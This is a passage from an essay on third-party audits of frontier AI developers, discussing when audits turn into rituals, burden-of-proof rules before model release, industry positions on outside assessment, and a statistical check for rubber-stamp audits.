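Audits in Gujarat had become a ritual before the experiment there, but some of the same auditors began to report truthfully when their incentives changed. Audits can therefore be more than a ritual, at least where someone can check the answer. Better incentives and repeat checks should help with abilities that evaluators can measure, such as breaking into a test network. But nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a future model would escape human control by taking a second measurement, as inspectors can with a chimney's emissions.

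Another reply is that a rule can leave the burden of proof with the company, as Anthropic's policy did with Claude Opus 4. A law could do the same by requiring approval before release and withholding that approval if an audit is inconclusive. Without such a rule, an auditor's refusal to endorse the company's case may have no effect. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that she wanted companies to have a duty to fix deficiencies, so that outside evaluation does not become "a checkbox exercise". The industry's position leaves much more to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or supplement internal ones "where appropriate".

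Ending audits would not by itself stop development. Companies would keep releasing models, with their own reports as the only evidence. Critics could answer that the public would then be more alarmed, which might lead to a real halt. Nobody has measured whether audits reduce the political pressure to stop.

An oversight body could make it easier to tell whether an audit system had become a ritual by publishing how many audits led to a correction, a new safeguard or a delay. If each audit had even a 10% chance of finding a serious problem, 30 in a row would come back clean only about 4% of the time. After such a run, either the companies would have become unusually careful or the auditors would have started missing problems, and the oversight body could send in a different team to find out which.
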